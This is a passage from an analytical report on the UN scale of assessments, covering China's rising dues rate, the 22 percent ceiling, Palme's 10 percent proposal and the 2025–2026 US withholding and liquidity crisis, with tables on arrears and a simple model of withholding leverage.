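| 19 | 19.9 | 22.0 (capped) |

China's current share of world income after debt relief, 18.354 percent, would give it a rate of nearly 22 percent if it were above the threshold in both calculations. It could then reach the ceiling without growing much faster than the world economy, as long as it kept its present share.

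China has probably not kept its earlier share of world income. Its output in dollars barely grew between 2021 and 2023, as the yuan weakened, while world output kept rising. If that pattern lasts through 2025, China's share could be closer to 17 percent, and its income per head could fall back below the world average. Its UN dues rate would then drop to about 17 or 18 percent, even though its economy had grown every year in real terms. But if China had 17 percent of world income, a 10 percent rise in the yuan against all other currencies would bring its share to about 18.4 percent, almost enough to reach the ceiling.

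China's rate for 2028–2030 therefore looks more likely to fall between 17 and 21 percent than to reach 22. If China did reach the ceiling in both calculations, the United States and China would together pay 44 percent, and any further rise in China's share of world income would increase other members' bills instead of its own.

### Who wants the method changed

China shares the position of the Group of 77, which treats eight elements of the method as non-negotiable, including the base periods, the debt adjustment and the low per capita income adjustment. The 22 percent ceiling is not one of the eight, and the Group calls it a political compromise that is contrary to the principle of capacity to pay. The Group wants the Assembly to use the review clause adopted with the ceiling in 2000, and it plans to request a full history of how arrears have been paid.

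Abolishing the ceiling would lower China's bill today, and might still do so after China reached the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the United States would pay its part of the low per capita income adjustment, which would cut the extra charge for every state above the threshold to about 9.6 percent. China's rate would then pass 22 percent only when it had about 20 percent of world income. With between 18.5 and 20 percent, China would be at the ceiling and still pay more than it would without one. It would have a financial reason to defend the ceiling only if its share of world income rose above 20 percent.

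The low per capita income adjustment creates a different conflict for China. Some Committee members, unnamed in the UN report, want to limit the discount to poorer countries. Lowering the threshold from the world average to the World Bank's line for lower-middle-income countries, $4,125, would cut the amount the adjustment shifts in the six-year calculation from 8.5 points to about 3. If China were above the threshold in both calculations, this would save it money, but the Group rejects the change because many of its other members would lose their discounts.

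Other members have proposed a limit on how far any state's rate may exceed its share of world income. The Statistics Division tested a limit of 20 percent above income share, which would lower Japan's rate from 6.93 to 6.6 percent. China's rate is only 8 percent above its income share, so the limit would not lower it, and China would probably have to cover part of the difference. Opponents argue that the limit would undo some of the relief for poorer countries, and some of them want a cap for the Group of 77 and China instead.

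Japan has defended changes in the scale by arguing that rates should follow the economy. In an earlier Assembly debate reported by IISD, its representative said Japan had paid more than 20 percent because it accepted that the rate reflected economic realities at the time, and asked others to accept the same reasoning. The UN General Assembly has asked the Committee for recommendations on the method by the session that will adopt the next scale. In June 2025, according to the United Nations, the Committee agreed only to keep studying all elements of the method.

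China's higher rate also affects organisations that follow the UN scale. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that the new scale would raise China's share of assessed contributions to the World Health Organization (WHO) from 15 to 20 percent, while the US share stayed at 22. President Trump had cited China's low payments as one reason for leaving the WHO. China resisted a planned increase in all members' contributions. At 20 percent, China would pay a fifth of every increase, so the higher rate gives it a stronger reason to oppose larger budgets even where it accepts the scale.

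### Japan at 20 percent

The United States and Japan together owed more than 40 percent of UN dues until 2006, so a joint share that large is not new. The joint share of the two largest payers then fell as Japan's rate fell, and rose again as China's rate rose.

Japan reached 20 percent with a smaller share of the world economy than China has now. In 2000 it had just under 15 percent of world product and paid about 38 percent more than that share, while China has 18.4 percent of world income and pays 8 percent more. Exchange rates have lowered Japan's rate since then. Over 2017–2022 its output grew slightly in real terms but shrank by 2.7 percent a year in dollars, because the yen lost value. China's rate could also fall quickly for reasons that have little to do with its real output.

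The two largest payers owe an even larger share of peacekeeping costs. In 2025 the US rate was 26.1584 percent and China's was 23.7851 percent, according to the United Nations schedule, for a total of 49.9 percent. Both rates are 18.9 percent higher than in the regular budget because permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge. In 2000 the two largest payers, the United States and Japan, owed about 51 percent. Japan is not a permanent member and paid only its regular rate, but the US rate was then 30.28 percent. If China reached 22 percent in the regular budget, it and the United States would each owe about 26 percent of peacekeeping costs, or 52 percent together.

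The relationship between the two largest payers has changed more than their joint share. Japan, the second-largest payer in 2000, was a US treaty ally, and both governments were seeking lower rates in that year's negotiation. China, now the second-largest, is the main US rival, has a veto in the Security Council, and belongs to the bloc that wants the General Assembly to reconsider the US ceiling.

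## Does a lower ceiling weaken one large payer's threat to withhold?

A lower ceiling weakens the threat if it brings the largest payer's share below the organisation's slack, the part of its income it can lose before it must stop essential work. The UN's cut from 25 to 22 percent in 2000 was probably too small to do that. A ceiling of 10 percent, usually credited to the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, would let an organisation with much less slack survive a complete refusal to pay. That ceiling would give less protection against a payer that demands only a small concession, threatens to leave, or makes large voluntary contributions.

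### Palme's proposal and the American reply

Palme addressed the UN General Assembly on 21 October 1985, at a commemoration of the UN's fortieth anniversary. Both the United States and the Soviet Union were then withholding dues. Palme argued that the sums were small by any measure, so governments that withheld them were acting for political reasons. He said a lower maximum share would make the UN less dependent on any one member and would "better reflect the fact that this Organization is the instrument of all nations". The other members would have to pay somewhat more, and he said Sweden was ready to discuss it.

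The prepared text, *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden* (1985), gives no percentage and attributes the idea to others. The figure of 10 percent comes from later accounts. It appears in Global Policy Forum's *Background & History* and in Deen's *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?* (2018). These two accounts are not independent, because Deen's source is James Paul, who ran the Forum for almost two decades. Some diplomats did discuss the figure at the time, however. Anwarul Chowdhury, then Bangladesh's deputy representative at the UN, told Deen that he had publicly called for a 10 percent limit in 1985.

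According to the Forum, several countries agreed with Palme, and a high-level paper on UN reform took up the idea. The German government told Washington that it should either pay what it owed or accept a lower rate. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, rejected the proposal without considering it. Paul says this was because the United States wanted to keep its financial hold over the UN.

Paul is a critic of US policy, but American demands at the time support his reading. In March 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *No more 'benign neglect'* reported that Shultz had complained of "taxation without representation". The United States paid a quarter of the budget, while developing countries that together paid 9 or 10 percent had the two-thirds majority needed to pass it. Congress was withholding a fifth of US funding for the UN until large contributors got more weight in budget votes.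 Palme's proposal would have reduced both the US bill and US leverage, but the United States wanted more control. In December 1986 the other members reluctantly accepted budgeting by consensus, which gave Washington an effective veto over spending. The US rate stayed at 25 percent.

Other governments had a simpler reason to let the idea drop. Cutting the US share from 25 to 10 percent would have shifted 15 percentage points to the other members, who paid the remaining 75 percent, and raised their bills by a fifth on average. Paul recalled that many preferred to keep their dues low, and that some reportedly paid the UN less than they spent running their New York missions.

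A decade later the United States itself was asking for a lower ceiling. In early 1996 Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, suggested a limit of 15 to 20 percent and justified it in almost the same words as Palme. That October the US representative asked the UN to reduce its "heavy dependence" on his country by lowering the ceiling to 20 percent, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Funds for MINURSO, UNOMIL until June 1997* (1996). Biden used the same argument for the 2000 deal, but a lower ceiling also meant a smaller bill for American legislators to fund. A cut of a few points was enough to reduce that bill, but making the UN as independent as Palme wanted required a much larger cut.

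### When a threat is decisive

A simple model shows how much larger. Suppose that the largest payer owes *c* percent of the budget and withholds a fraction *f* of what it owes, while the organisation has slack of *s* percent. The threat is decisive, in the sense that carrying it out would stop essential work, if

*f* × *c* > *s*

A state that owes 25 percent of the budget and pays nothing removes 91 days of spending a year. At 22 percent it removes 80 days, and at 10 percent 37. Slack of 15 percent covers 55 days, so a complete refusal is decisive under either of the UN's last two ceilings, 25 and 22 percent. Slack of 30 percent covers 110 days, so a refusal is not decisive under either. Cutting the ceiling from 25 to 22 percent changes the outcome only if slack is between 22 and 25 percent, while cutting it from 25 to 10 percent changes the outcome if slack is anywhere between 10 and 25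 percent.

The table gives the percentage of its dues that the largest payer must withhold to use up the slack.

| Slack (% of income) | Ceiling of 25% | Ceiling of 22% | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 23 | 50 |
| 15 | 60 | 68 | Not possible |
| 23 | 92 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 30 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

A lower ceiling also makes it easier for the other members to replace the money if one large payer withholds it, because the shortfall is smaller and they already pay more of the budget. If a 25 percent payer stops paying, the others must raise their contributions by 33 percent to cover the loss. With a 22 percent payer the increase is 28 percent, and with a 10 percent payer it is 11 percent.

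The UN's finances in 2025 give a rough idea of how large a shortfall it can absorb. At the end of September, 57 members owed $1.87 billion to the regular budget, including $1.5 billion owed by the United States, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Suggest Delaying Credit Returns, Call Out United States' Payment Defaults* (2025). The shortage had forced the UN to operate at 83 percent of its approved budget. Its commission for Asia and the Pacific closed its headquarters building for months, stopped hiring and cut back research. Singapore's representative, speaking for the countries of South-East Asia, warned of "a real risk of bankruptcy going into 2027".

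If losing 17 percent of its budget brought the UN that close to failure, the most it could absorb was well below 22 percent. A complete US refusal to pay would therefore have exceeded that limit whether the US share was 25 percent or 22, whereas a member paying 10 percent probably could not have caused a crisis of this size alone. This estimate is rough because members disagree about which work is essential. In the same debate, Russia's representative objected that the Secretariat had chosen the cuts without consulting members.

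The length of a refusal also matters, because an organisation can live with a smaller programme for years but can spend a reserve only once. A reserve worth 30 percent of annual spending would cover a 25 percent payer's refusal for about 14 months, a 22 percent payer's for 16 months, and a 10 percent payer's for three years. A ceiling slows the growth of a payer's debt but doesn't limit its eventual size. The US debt of $1.5 billion in 2025 equalled about 43 percent of that year's contributions, nearly twice the annual US share.

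### Partial withholding and cheap demands

States rarely withhold all their dues. In 1985 the United States paid $124 million of the $198 million it owed the regular budget, and the Global Policy Forum reports that the UN had to cut its spending by 10 percent. The unpaid 37 percent of US dues came to about 9 percent of the regular budget. Withholding part of the bill also carries less risk, because Article 19 takes away a state's vote only when its arrears reach two years' dues. A state that pays half its bill each year can do so for four years before it loses its vote.

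This objection fails under the same model, because a lower ceiling proportionally reduces the loss from any partial refusal to pay. If the United States had owed 10 percent of the UN's budget in 1985 and withheld the same fraction of its dues, the UN would have lost less than 4 percent of its budget. With slack of 5 percent, a country that owes 22 percent can be decisive by withholding less than a quarter of its dues, while a country that owes 10 percent must withhold half.

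Withholding aimed at one programme does less harm to that programme if all dues go into a common fund. In 1983 Congress barred US money from UN programmes that supported the Palestine Liberation Organization or SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. According to the Forum, the immediate effect on the UN budget was slight. Suppose a programme takes 4 percent of a budget and a 22 percent payer refuses to fund its share of that programme. With pooled dues, the organisation loses 0.88 percent of its income and can spread the loss over all its work. If the programme has a separate budget, it loses 22 percent of its money. Pooling therefore protects an unpopular programme more than a ceiling does, although a lower ceiling helps in both cases.

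A threat to withhold money can also succeed when the sum is not decisive, if the organisation would rather meet the demand than lose the money. In January 1994 the US Senate voted unanimously to withhold $129 million unless the UN withdrew the accreditation of ILGA, an international federation of lesbian and gay groups. UN members withdrew it. *A New United Nations Funding Mechanism* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) puts assessed contributions to the UN Secretariat at $1,135 million in 1995, so the threatened sum equalled about 11 percent of a year's regular budget. Under a 10 percent ceiling, the United States would still have owed about $114 million and could have made almost the same threat.

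The model's single threshold does not cover cases like this one. Members will usually weigh the loss against the concession, so a lower ceiling reduces what a payer can extract. Cutting the ceiling from 25 to 22 percent reduced the largest possible loss by 12 percent, while cutting it from 25 to 10 would reduce it by 60 percent. A lower ceiling should deter demands for large concessions, such as a change in voting rules, but it does little to protect a small organisation or minority that most governments lose nothing by excluding.

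### Withholding to save money

The model applies only if the payer wants something from the organisation. If a government just wants to keep the money, no concession would persuade it to resume paying. Palme thought this motive unlikely, and the sums support his view for the United States. Lopez-Claros and colleagues put US assessed contributions at $9.88 per American in 2015 and defence spending at $2,050 per American in the 2018 fiscal year, a gap far too wide for the difference in years to matter.

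Legislators can still value small savings, and they may disagree with their own diplomats. In August 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Calls U.S. Debt to U.N. 'a Disgrace'* reported that Shultz, who had rejected Palme's idea three years earlier, was now urging payment. Congress had withheld the money out of anger at what it saw as anti-American actions at the UN. The other members had accepted consensus budgeting in 1986 on the understanding that the United States would clear its arrears, but two years later it owed a record $308 million to the regular budget.

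Broken promises of this kind weaken a state's threat to withhold, because other members have little reason to make concessions to a state that may not pay afterwards. However, they do not reduce the shortfall if the state does withhold. A lower ceiling reduces it whatever the payer's motive, because the organisation never comes to rely on the extra money. It may also bring the bill down to a sum that a reluctant legislature will pay, though that sum can fall again. Deen reported that by 2018 the Trump administration was planning to reduce the US contribution below 22 percent.

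### Influence that a ceiling does not limit

Observers disagree about how much influence a large share brings. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Leverage at the U.N.* argued that American money had bought very little, because most members usually ignored US views. Lopez-Claros and colleagues see more leverage and trace it to the voting rules. In the 2019–2021 scale, the two-thirds of members with the smallest shares together paid 1.633 percent of the budget, yet they had enough votes to pass it. Those members refused to give large payers more votes, which left money as the large payers' main source of influence. The two views are compatible if a state gains little by paying and much more by threatening to stop. Heritage wanted Washington to use its funding more aggressively, so it had reason to stress how little paying had achieved.

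Some threats depend on a state's importance more than its dues. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo and faced the loss of its General Assembly vote. It threatened to leave the UN, and the other members compromised. Its share in 1964 was 14.97 percent, so a 15 percent ceiling would not have lowered its bill. A ceiling can reduce only the financial part of such a threat, the dues lost if the state leaves. It does not affect a state's veto in the Security Council or the consensus rule, which lets a state hold up the UN budget whatever its share.

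A larger gap in the protection is that the ceiling doesn't limit voluntary contributions. Kul Gautam, a former deputy head of UNICEF who supports the 10 percent ceiling, gave Deen two examples of donor pressure that it would not have prevented. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, changed a report on Saudi attacks that harmed children in Yemen after Saudi Arabia threatened to withhold funds. Saudi Arabia's assessed share was far below 10 percent. In 2005, President George W. Bush pressed Kofi Annan to appoint an American head of UNICEF within 72 hours. UNICEF receives no assessed contributions, so a ceiling on them would not have affected its funding.

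In 2016, the UN system received $26.7 billion in earmarked voluntary contributions, nearly twice the $14 billion it received in assessed contributions. Baumann and Haug (2024), in *Financing the United Nations*, argue that this dependence on voluntary money undermines multilateral cooperation, and they recommend reforming the assessed system.

A lower ceiling could even strengthen a large payer's threat to withhold. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1971) describes a proposal by the Lodge Commission, a presidential advisory body, to cut the US share of the assessed budget to 25 percent while maintaining and increasing total US contributions. The United States could then direct or stop at will money that it had been obliged to pay. A ceiling therefore protects an organisation best if it also limits voluntary contributions, or at least keeps them out of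 its essential work.

### Cuts won by withholding

The deal of 2000 raises a different worry, that a state which gets a lower rate by withholding will try again. Helms told the Senate in February 2001 that the pressure had worked, then asked "what next?", according to the Congressional Record. He wanted Congress to stop growth in the UN budget, shrink a public information office of more than 800 people, and watch the cost of renovating the New York headquarters. He did not ask for a lower ceiling in that speech, but the 1999 law had already set 20 percent as the next target.

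Small cuts are especially open to this objection. Suppose that slack is 15 percent and members lower the ceiling by three points each time the largest payer withholds. The ceiling falls from 25 percent to 22, 19, 16 and then 13, so the payer can win four reductions before a complete refusal stops being decisive. A single cut to 10 percent would give the payer a larger reward once, but leave it with a much weaker threat. An organisation that sets a low ceiling when it is founded avoids the problem, because no state has yet withheld anything to obtain that ceiling.

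Developing countries have drawn the opposite lesson from the UN's experience. In October 2025, Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, complained that the ceiling benefits only the largest debtor. She added that this state was able to pay and kept special privileges in the Security Council. Her point was that the United States had received a discount and was still not paying.

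Schaefer (2026) pointed out in testimony to a US House committee that over two-thirds of UN members pay less than their share of world income under various relief rules. The United States is therefore not the only member with a discount, but this does not answer the Group's complaint, because most of the other discounts go to poor or indebted states.

Raising the ceiling would be fairer by the standard of capacity to pay, but it would increase the damage from withholding. Without a ceiling, a complete US refusal to pay would cost the UN about 28.7 percent of its assessed income instead of 22 percent. Palme faced the same conflict in 1985. Paul told Deen that Palme generally wanted the richest members to pay the most, but that he cared more about protecting the UN from pressure by its largest payer.

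## What happened when the UN's largest payers withheld or paid late?

The United States withheld part of its dues in the mid-1980s, when the ceiling was 25 percent, and all of its regular-budget dues in 2025, when the ceiling was 22 percent. The second withholding did far more damage because it cost the UN nearly a quarter of a year's income, and by May 2026 officials were warning that the UN would run out of cash in mid-August. Both times, the United States got some of what it wanted and still owed large sums afterwards. China, whose share is now almost as large, paid its regular-budget dues in full but months late, and there is no public evidence that it used the delay to bargain.

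### The demand for weighted votes in 1985

The American demand for more weight in budget votes came from an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon, which Congress passed in August 1985. It limited US payments to 20 percent of the UN's budget, 5 percentage points less than the 25 percent the United States owed, until members had votes in proportion to what they paid. The limit applied from the US fiscal year that began in October 1986, so the $74 million the United States left unpaid in 1985 must have had other causes.

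The UN could hardly have met the demand as written, because ending the rule of one vote per member would have required amending the Charter. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any amendment. In December 1986 the Assembly instead used resolution 41/213 to ask the Committee for Programme and Coordination, a small group of states that reviews the UN's plans, to agree on the outline of each budget by consensus. The United States sat on the committee, so it could hold up a total it disliked. The Assembly also endorsed much of an expert group's report, which had recommended cutting staff by 15 percent and the most senior posts by 25 percent.

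An informal veto over spending was a large concession to a threat that affected only 5 percent of the budget. But it cost the other members no money, and some of them wanted it too. Japan, then a major contributor with no large debt, had proposed the expert group. The threat probably hastened a change that several large payers already favoured, but the United States still did not pay in full.

### From part of the bill to all of it

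Shortfalls continued after the arrears deal of 2000. Congress relaxed its 25 percent limit on peacekeeping payments in some years but has enforced it since 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) reports cash shortages in both UN budgets since at least 2019. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without paying the second half of its 2024 dues, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026).

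The Trump administration paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025. At its request, Congress also cancelled previously approved UN funding. This suggests that the administration wanted to save the money as well as bargain with it.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote to members in January 2026 that the situation was "categorically different" from earlier periods of unpaid dues because governments had formally announced decisions not to pay. *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the UN had collected 76.7 percent of its assessed contributions for 2025. The missing 23.3 percent is slightly more than the US share of 22 percent, so a US refusal to pay could account for almost all of the gap.

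The bills for 2026 raised the US debt to the regular budget to $2.196 billion in January. By the end of April the debt was $2.037 billion, which implies payments of about $159 million. In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million towards peacekeeping, according to *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Reuters report.

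The table shows the debts at three dates. The earlier figures come from the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025) and *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). For September 2026, the US debts come from Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), and the totals come from an Indian diplomat, as reported in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

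| Unpaid ($ million) | 30 September 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget: United States | 1,500 | 2,040 | 1,310 |
| Regular budget: China | 192 | 429 | 0 |
| Regular budget: all members | 1,870 | 2,800 | 1,460 |
| Peacekeeping: United States | 2,360 | 2,250 | 2,950 |
| Peacekeeping: China | 685 | 870 | about 660 (estimate) |
| Peacekeeping: all members | 3,700 | 3,500 | 4,100 |

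Washington disputes the size of its debt and puts the total much lower, partly because it excludes money it does not intend to pay. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters report of August 2026, lists about $153 million of "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council. These withholdings are a small part of the total and resemble the 1980s refusals to fund particular programmes.

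### How the cash ran down

When dues do not arrive, the UN has to draw on its reserves and then slow its spending, which is difficult because salaries take up about 70 percent of the regular budget. By October 2025 it had used up its first reserve, the Working Capital Fund, and expected to start on its second, the Special Account. After that it had only the surplus cash of closed war crimes tribunals, which it had already used in 2024.

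The UN avoided default mainly by spending less. The Secretariat set out to save $345 million in 2024 and planned to save $400 million in 2025. In March 2025, after reassessing how much members were likely to pay, it raised that year's target to about $600 million.

The UN's regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than the previous one, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. But its cash would not cover even the smaller budget, so the Secretariat kept spending below the budgeted amount.

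In May 2026 Catherine Pollard, the UN's top management official, told the Assembly's budget committee that the regular budget had enough cash to meet legal obligations only until mid-August. By the end of April, 106 members had paid in full, more than by that date in any of the previous 20 years, but these smaller contributors could not make up for one that owed 22 percent of the budget.

On 1 July, Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN controller, gave a slightly later date, saying that the money would be gone by September unless more came in (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). *ООН рискует к осени остаться без денег* (2026), a brief Russian account of his remarks in Внешнеэкономические связи, reports his warning that a delay by either Washington or Beijing could cause a collapse that month.

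China settled its bill on 1 September and the US payment followed within weeks. Together the two countries paid up to $1.15 billion after April, about a third of a year's budget. The UN did not have to close its headquarters or cancel the September meeting of world leaders, both of which an official had warned of in January. Ronny Patz, an expert on UN finance, had predicted that a large US payment would get the UN through the year but leave it with no reserves.

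### Paying back money that never arrived

A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to deduct any unspent part of its budget from members' later bills. This made sense when a project had cost less than planned, but the rule also applied when the UN had spent less because members had not paid.

Suppose the approved budget is 100 every year and a state that owes 22 percent pays nothing. The UN collects and spends 78, then credits the unspent 22 against the next round of bills, which now total 78. The state again pays nothing, so the UN collects 78 percent of 78, or about 61. That leaves 39 of the budget unspent, so the following bills total only 61. The state that pays nothing gets its share of the credits too.

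The table shows what the UN would collect in each round if it had no reserves and the largest payer never paid.

| Share of the non-paying state (%) | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 56 | 42 |
| 22 | 78 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 90 | 81 | 73 |

The real decline would have been slower, because the regular budget took about two years to turn unspent money into credits. The effect also reverses if the state pays its arrears, since the UN then receives money it has already credited to members. But a long refusal could do harm far out of proportion to the payer's share, and a lower ceiling would reduce that harm by more with each round.

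Ramanathan told Xinhua that the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, about 13 percent of the 2026 total. Based on its share of dues, the United States would have received about $92 million of this, although its own refusal to pay had caused most of the underspending. The UN would have had to return another $225 million from peacekeeping funds in July 2026 and $900 million in July 2027.

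Members took a long time to agree on a change. In October 2025 Switzerland and others proposed deferring the credits, but the budget committee ended its session in March 2026 without a decision. The Group of 77 and China blamed late documents, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). China had argued in February that stopping the credits would not solve the underlying problem, which it said was the largest contributor's arrears. By May China supported a pilot scheme.

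On 30 June the Assembly adopted a four-year trial rule under which the UN returns unspent funds only when it has the cash. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026) puts the returns due over the following 12 months at about $320 million, down from $1.5 billion. The states that had paid gave up most of these credits, in effect leaving over a billion dollars with the UN to cover what others had not paid.

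In the example above, the new rule keeps the UN's income at 78 in every round. This stops the loss from compounding but does not replace the missing 22. The rule helps less with late payments, because money that arrives in December, too late to spend, is still cash that can go back to members.

### What Washington asked for and what it got

In April 2026 the US administration reportedly circulated a document offering to pay a "significant" portion of its dues that year if Guterres made certain reforms. According to the Congressional Research Service, these reforms included changes to the UN pension system and the removal of more senior posts. The administration also wanted lower staff pay, fewer peacekeeping missions and stronger internal oversight.

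By then the UN had made its biggest cuts. Guterres had proposed cutting $577 million, or 15 percent, from his original plan for the 2026 budget, but the Assembly restored about $210 million of that in December 2025. Some accounts give 15 percent as the final cut, but that was the size of his proposal. In June 2026 the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, down 10 percent.

President Trump told the Assembly in September that he had saved over $1 billion by cutting UN bureaucracy, according to a White House account in Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The reductions in the two budgets total roughly $0.8 billion a year for all members. At the rates the United States is charged, they would lower its bills by about $200 million.

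It is hard to tell how much of this the United States won by bargaining, because an organisation that loses a fifth of its income has to shrink whether or not anyone demands it. Guterres launched UN80, the reform programme behind many of the cuts, in March 2025, the same month the Secretariat raised its savings target. Russia's representative argued that UN80 was a reaction to the cash crisis and that many of its "reforms" were just budget cuts.

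Some of the UN's savings had causes other than unpaid dues. UN News' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025) attributes the planned cut of more than 21 percent in special political missions largely to mission closures and leaner staffing. The UN had also saved $126 million since 2017 by ending leases in New York, and those savings began well before the present crisis.

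The pension changes would be better evidence of leverage if the UN adopted them, because it could refuse them and still balance its budget. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed them among the administration's aims, which suggests the UN had not adopted them. Congress also required each organisation it funds to sign an agreement giving US auditors timely access to its financial data, but by June no UN body had signed one.

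The September payment has two plausible explanations. An American official had said in August that any payment would depend on continued reform, which fits the April offer. But the United States also risked losing its Assembly vote under Article 19. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters that this would probably happen in January unless the United States paid more. After the transfer, the UN confirmed that the United States would keep its vote in 2027.

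The US payment of $725 million to the regular budget was slightly less than its bill for one year, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* puts at more than $760 million. The payment protected the US vote but left $1.31 billion unpaid. Article 19 may therefore have helped to get a reluctant government to pay, but only enough to keep its arrears below the limit.

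### China's late payments

Members have 30 days to pay after the UN bills them, so the 2026 deadline was 8 February. China finished paying on 1 September, almost seven months late, according to the United Nations (2026) list of contributions. In 2025 it finished on 29 October. transnational.live's *The UN's Financing Crisis* (2025) gives China's completion dates as 23 November in 2022 and 27 December in 2024, but this blog is unreliable on China because it understates the country's share and omits the October 2025 payment.

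China appears to have paid its 2026 dues in instalments. Several news reports state that it paid $641.4 million on 1 September 2026, but that was its bill for the whole year, and the UN's list shows only the date when a state finished paying. China owed $429 million at the end of April, so it had apparently paid about a third by then. It had also paid part of its debt by the end of September 2025, when $192 million remained.

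Such a delay still matters, because the $429 million would have covered about 45 days of UN spending in 2026 and the reserves were empty. The Secretariat cannot safely hire staff or sign contracts with money that may arrive in any month between May and December. If the money comes in the last weeks of the year, the UN cannot use it in time, and the work planned for that year does not happen.

However, paying late is less dangerous than refusing to pay. A UN official told reporters in January 2026 that operations usually resume when late funds arrive, and that China has consistently paid 100 percent of what it owes. The UN can plan around a late payer if it has enough reserves and a reliable payment date. In 2026 it had neither. The reserves were gone, mainly because the US had withheld dues, so a delay that the UN could once have absorbed threatened its payroll.

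No available source shows China attaching a demand to its payments. Its delegate told the budget committee in May 2026 that "payments must not be made with strings attached", according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026). He criticised the United States and cited China's record of paying in full. China could still have made a threat in private, since it would not appear in such debates.

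Members also have a simpler motive to pay late, since the UN charges no interest on late dues and the delay amounts to a free loan. At an interest rate of 4 percent, holding $429 million from February to September would be worth about $10 million. That is little to a government of China's size, but China loses nothing by paying late as long as it pays before its arrears affect its vote.

### Who owes the peacekeeping money

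Surendra Adhana, the Indian diplomat, told the budget committee in October 2026 that two members, which he did not name, owed roughly 88 percent of the $4.1 billion in unpaid peacekeeping dues. The United States must be one, because it owed $2.95 billion, or 72 percent of the total. The other would then owe about $660 million. It is almost certainly China, which owed $870 million in April, because no other member except the United States owed more than $94 million.

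The 25 percent limit on US payments explains only part of the US debt. On a $5.1 billion budget, the gap between that limit and the US rate is about $59 million a year. Yet the debt rose by $700 million between April and September 2026, even though the US paid $102 million. New bills for the year beginning in July probably account for much of the increase, and some of that money may be late rather than withheld.

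Peacekeeping has a source of credit that the regular budget lacks, because governments supply the troops and much of the equipment and the UN pays them back afterwards. In May 2026 the UN was up to date with payments for troops but three quarterly payments behind on equipment, for which it owed about $483 million. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77, complained that this forced many developing countries to finance the missions themselves.

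The delay lets missions continue after the largest payers stop paying, so peacekeeping can seem better able to absorb missed payments than it is. The UN still cut peacekeeping spending by 15 percent in 2025–2026 because it expected lower payments, and Singapore's representative said the restrictions had "drastically affected" the missions' ability to operate safely.

### What the lower ceiling changed

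The 22 percent ceiling reduced the damage in 2025 and 2026, but only slightly. If the United States had owed 25 percent, its refusal to pay would have cost the regular budget about $105 million more each year. The two-year total equals about 22 days of spending, so the cash might have run out in late July instead of mid-August.

How much of its bill the United States withheld mattered far more than the three-point cut.

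| | 1985–1986 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 25% | 22% |
| Share of US regular-budget dues unpaid | 37% in 1985 | 100% in 2025 |
| Loss to the regular budget | About 9% | About 22% |
| Main US demand | Votes in proportion to dues | Smaller staff, pension changes |
| What the UN did | Consensus on the budget outline, staff cuts | Smaller budgets, 2,900 fewer posts |
| US debt afterwards | $308 million to the regular budget in 1988 | $1.31 billion to the regular budget in September 2026 |

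The UN lost less money in the Reagan years than in 2025 but made a larger change to how it takes decisions, so leverage depends on more than the money at stake. The difference may lie in what each administration wanted. Reagan's demand was about control of the budget, an aim that other large payers partly shared. By 2025 Washington already had its informal veto, and it was asking for cuts that its own refusal to pay would force anyway.

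China's conduct also suggests that a large share does not by itself lead a state to withhold. In 2025 China's rate was two percentage points below the US rate, and China paid its regular budget dues in full while the United States paid nothing. Japan owed over 20 percent in 2000 and also paid. Whether a government withholds has depended more on domestic politics and its opinion of the UN than on the size of its share.

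These few cases cannot show how a lower ceiling affects bargaining. The same country withheld in both episodes, and much else changed over the four decades between them, including the end of the Cold War and the near-exhaustion of the UN's reserves. The 2000 cut may also have encouraged later refusals to pay, even as it made each one slightly less costly to the UN. No one recorded the threats that a lower ceiling might have deterred. Isolating the ceiling's effect would require a payer that withheld the same fraction of its dues under both ceilings while the UN had similar reserves, and the United States has not done that.

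## How do existing inspection bodies divide their costs, and have large payers used them?

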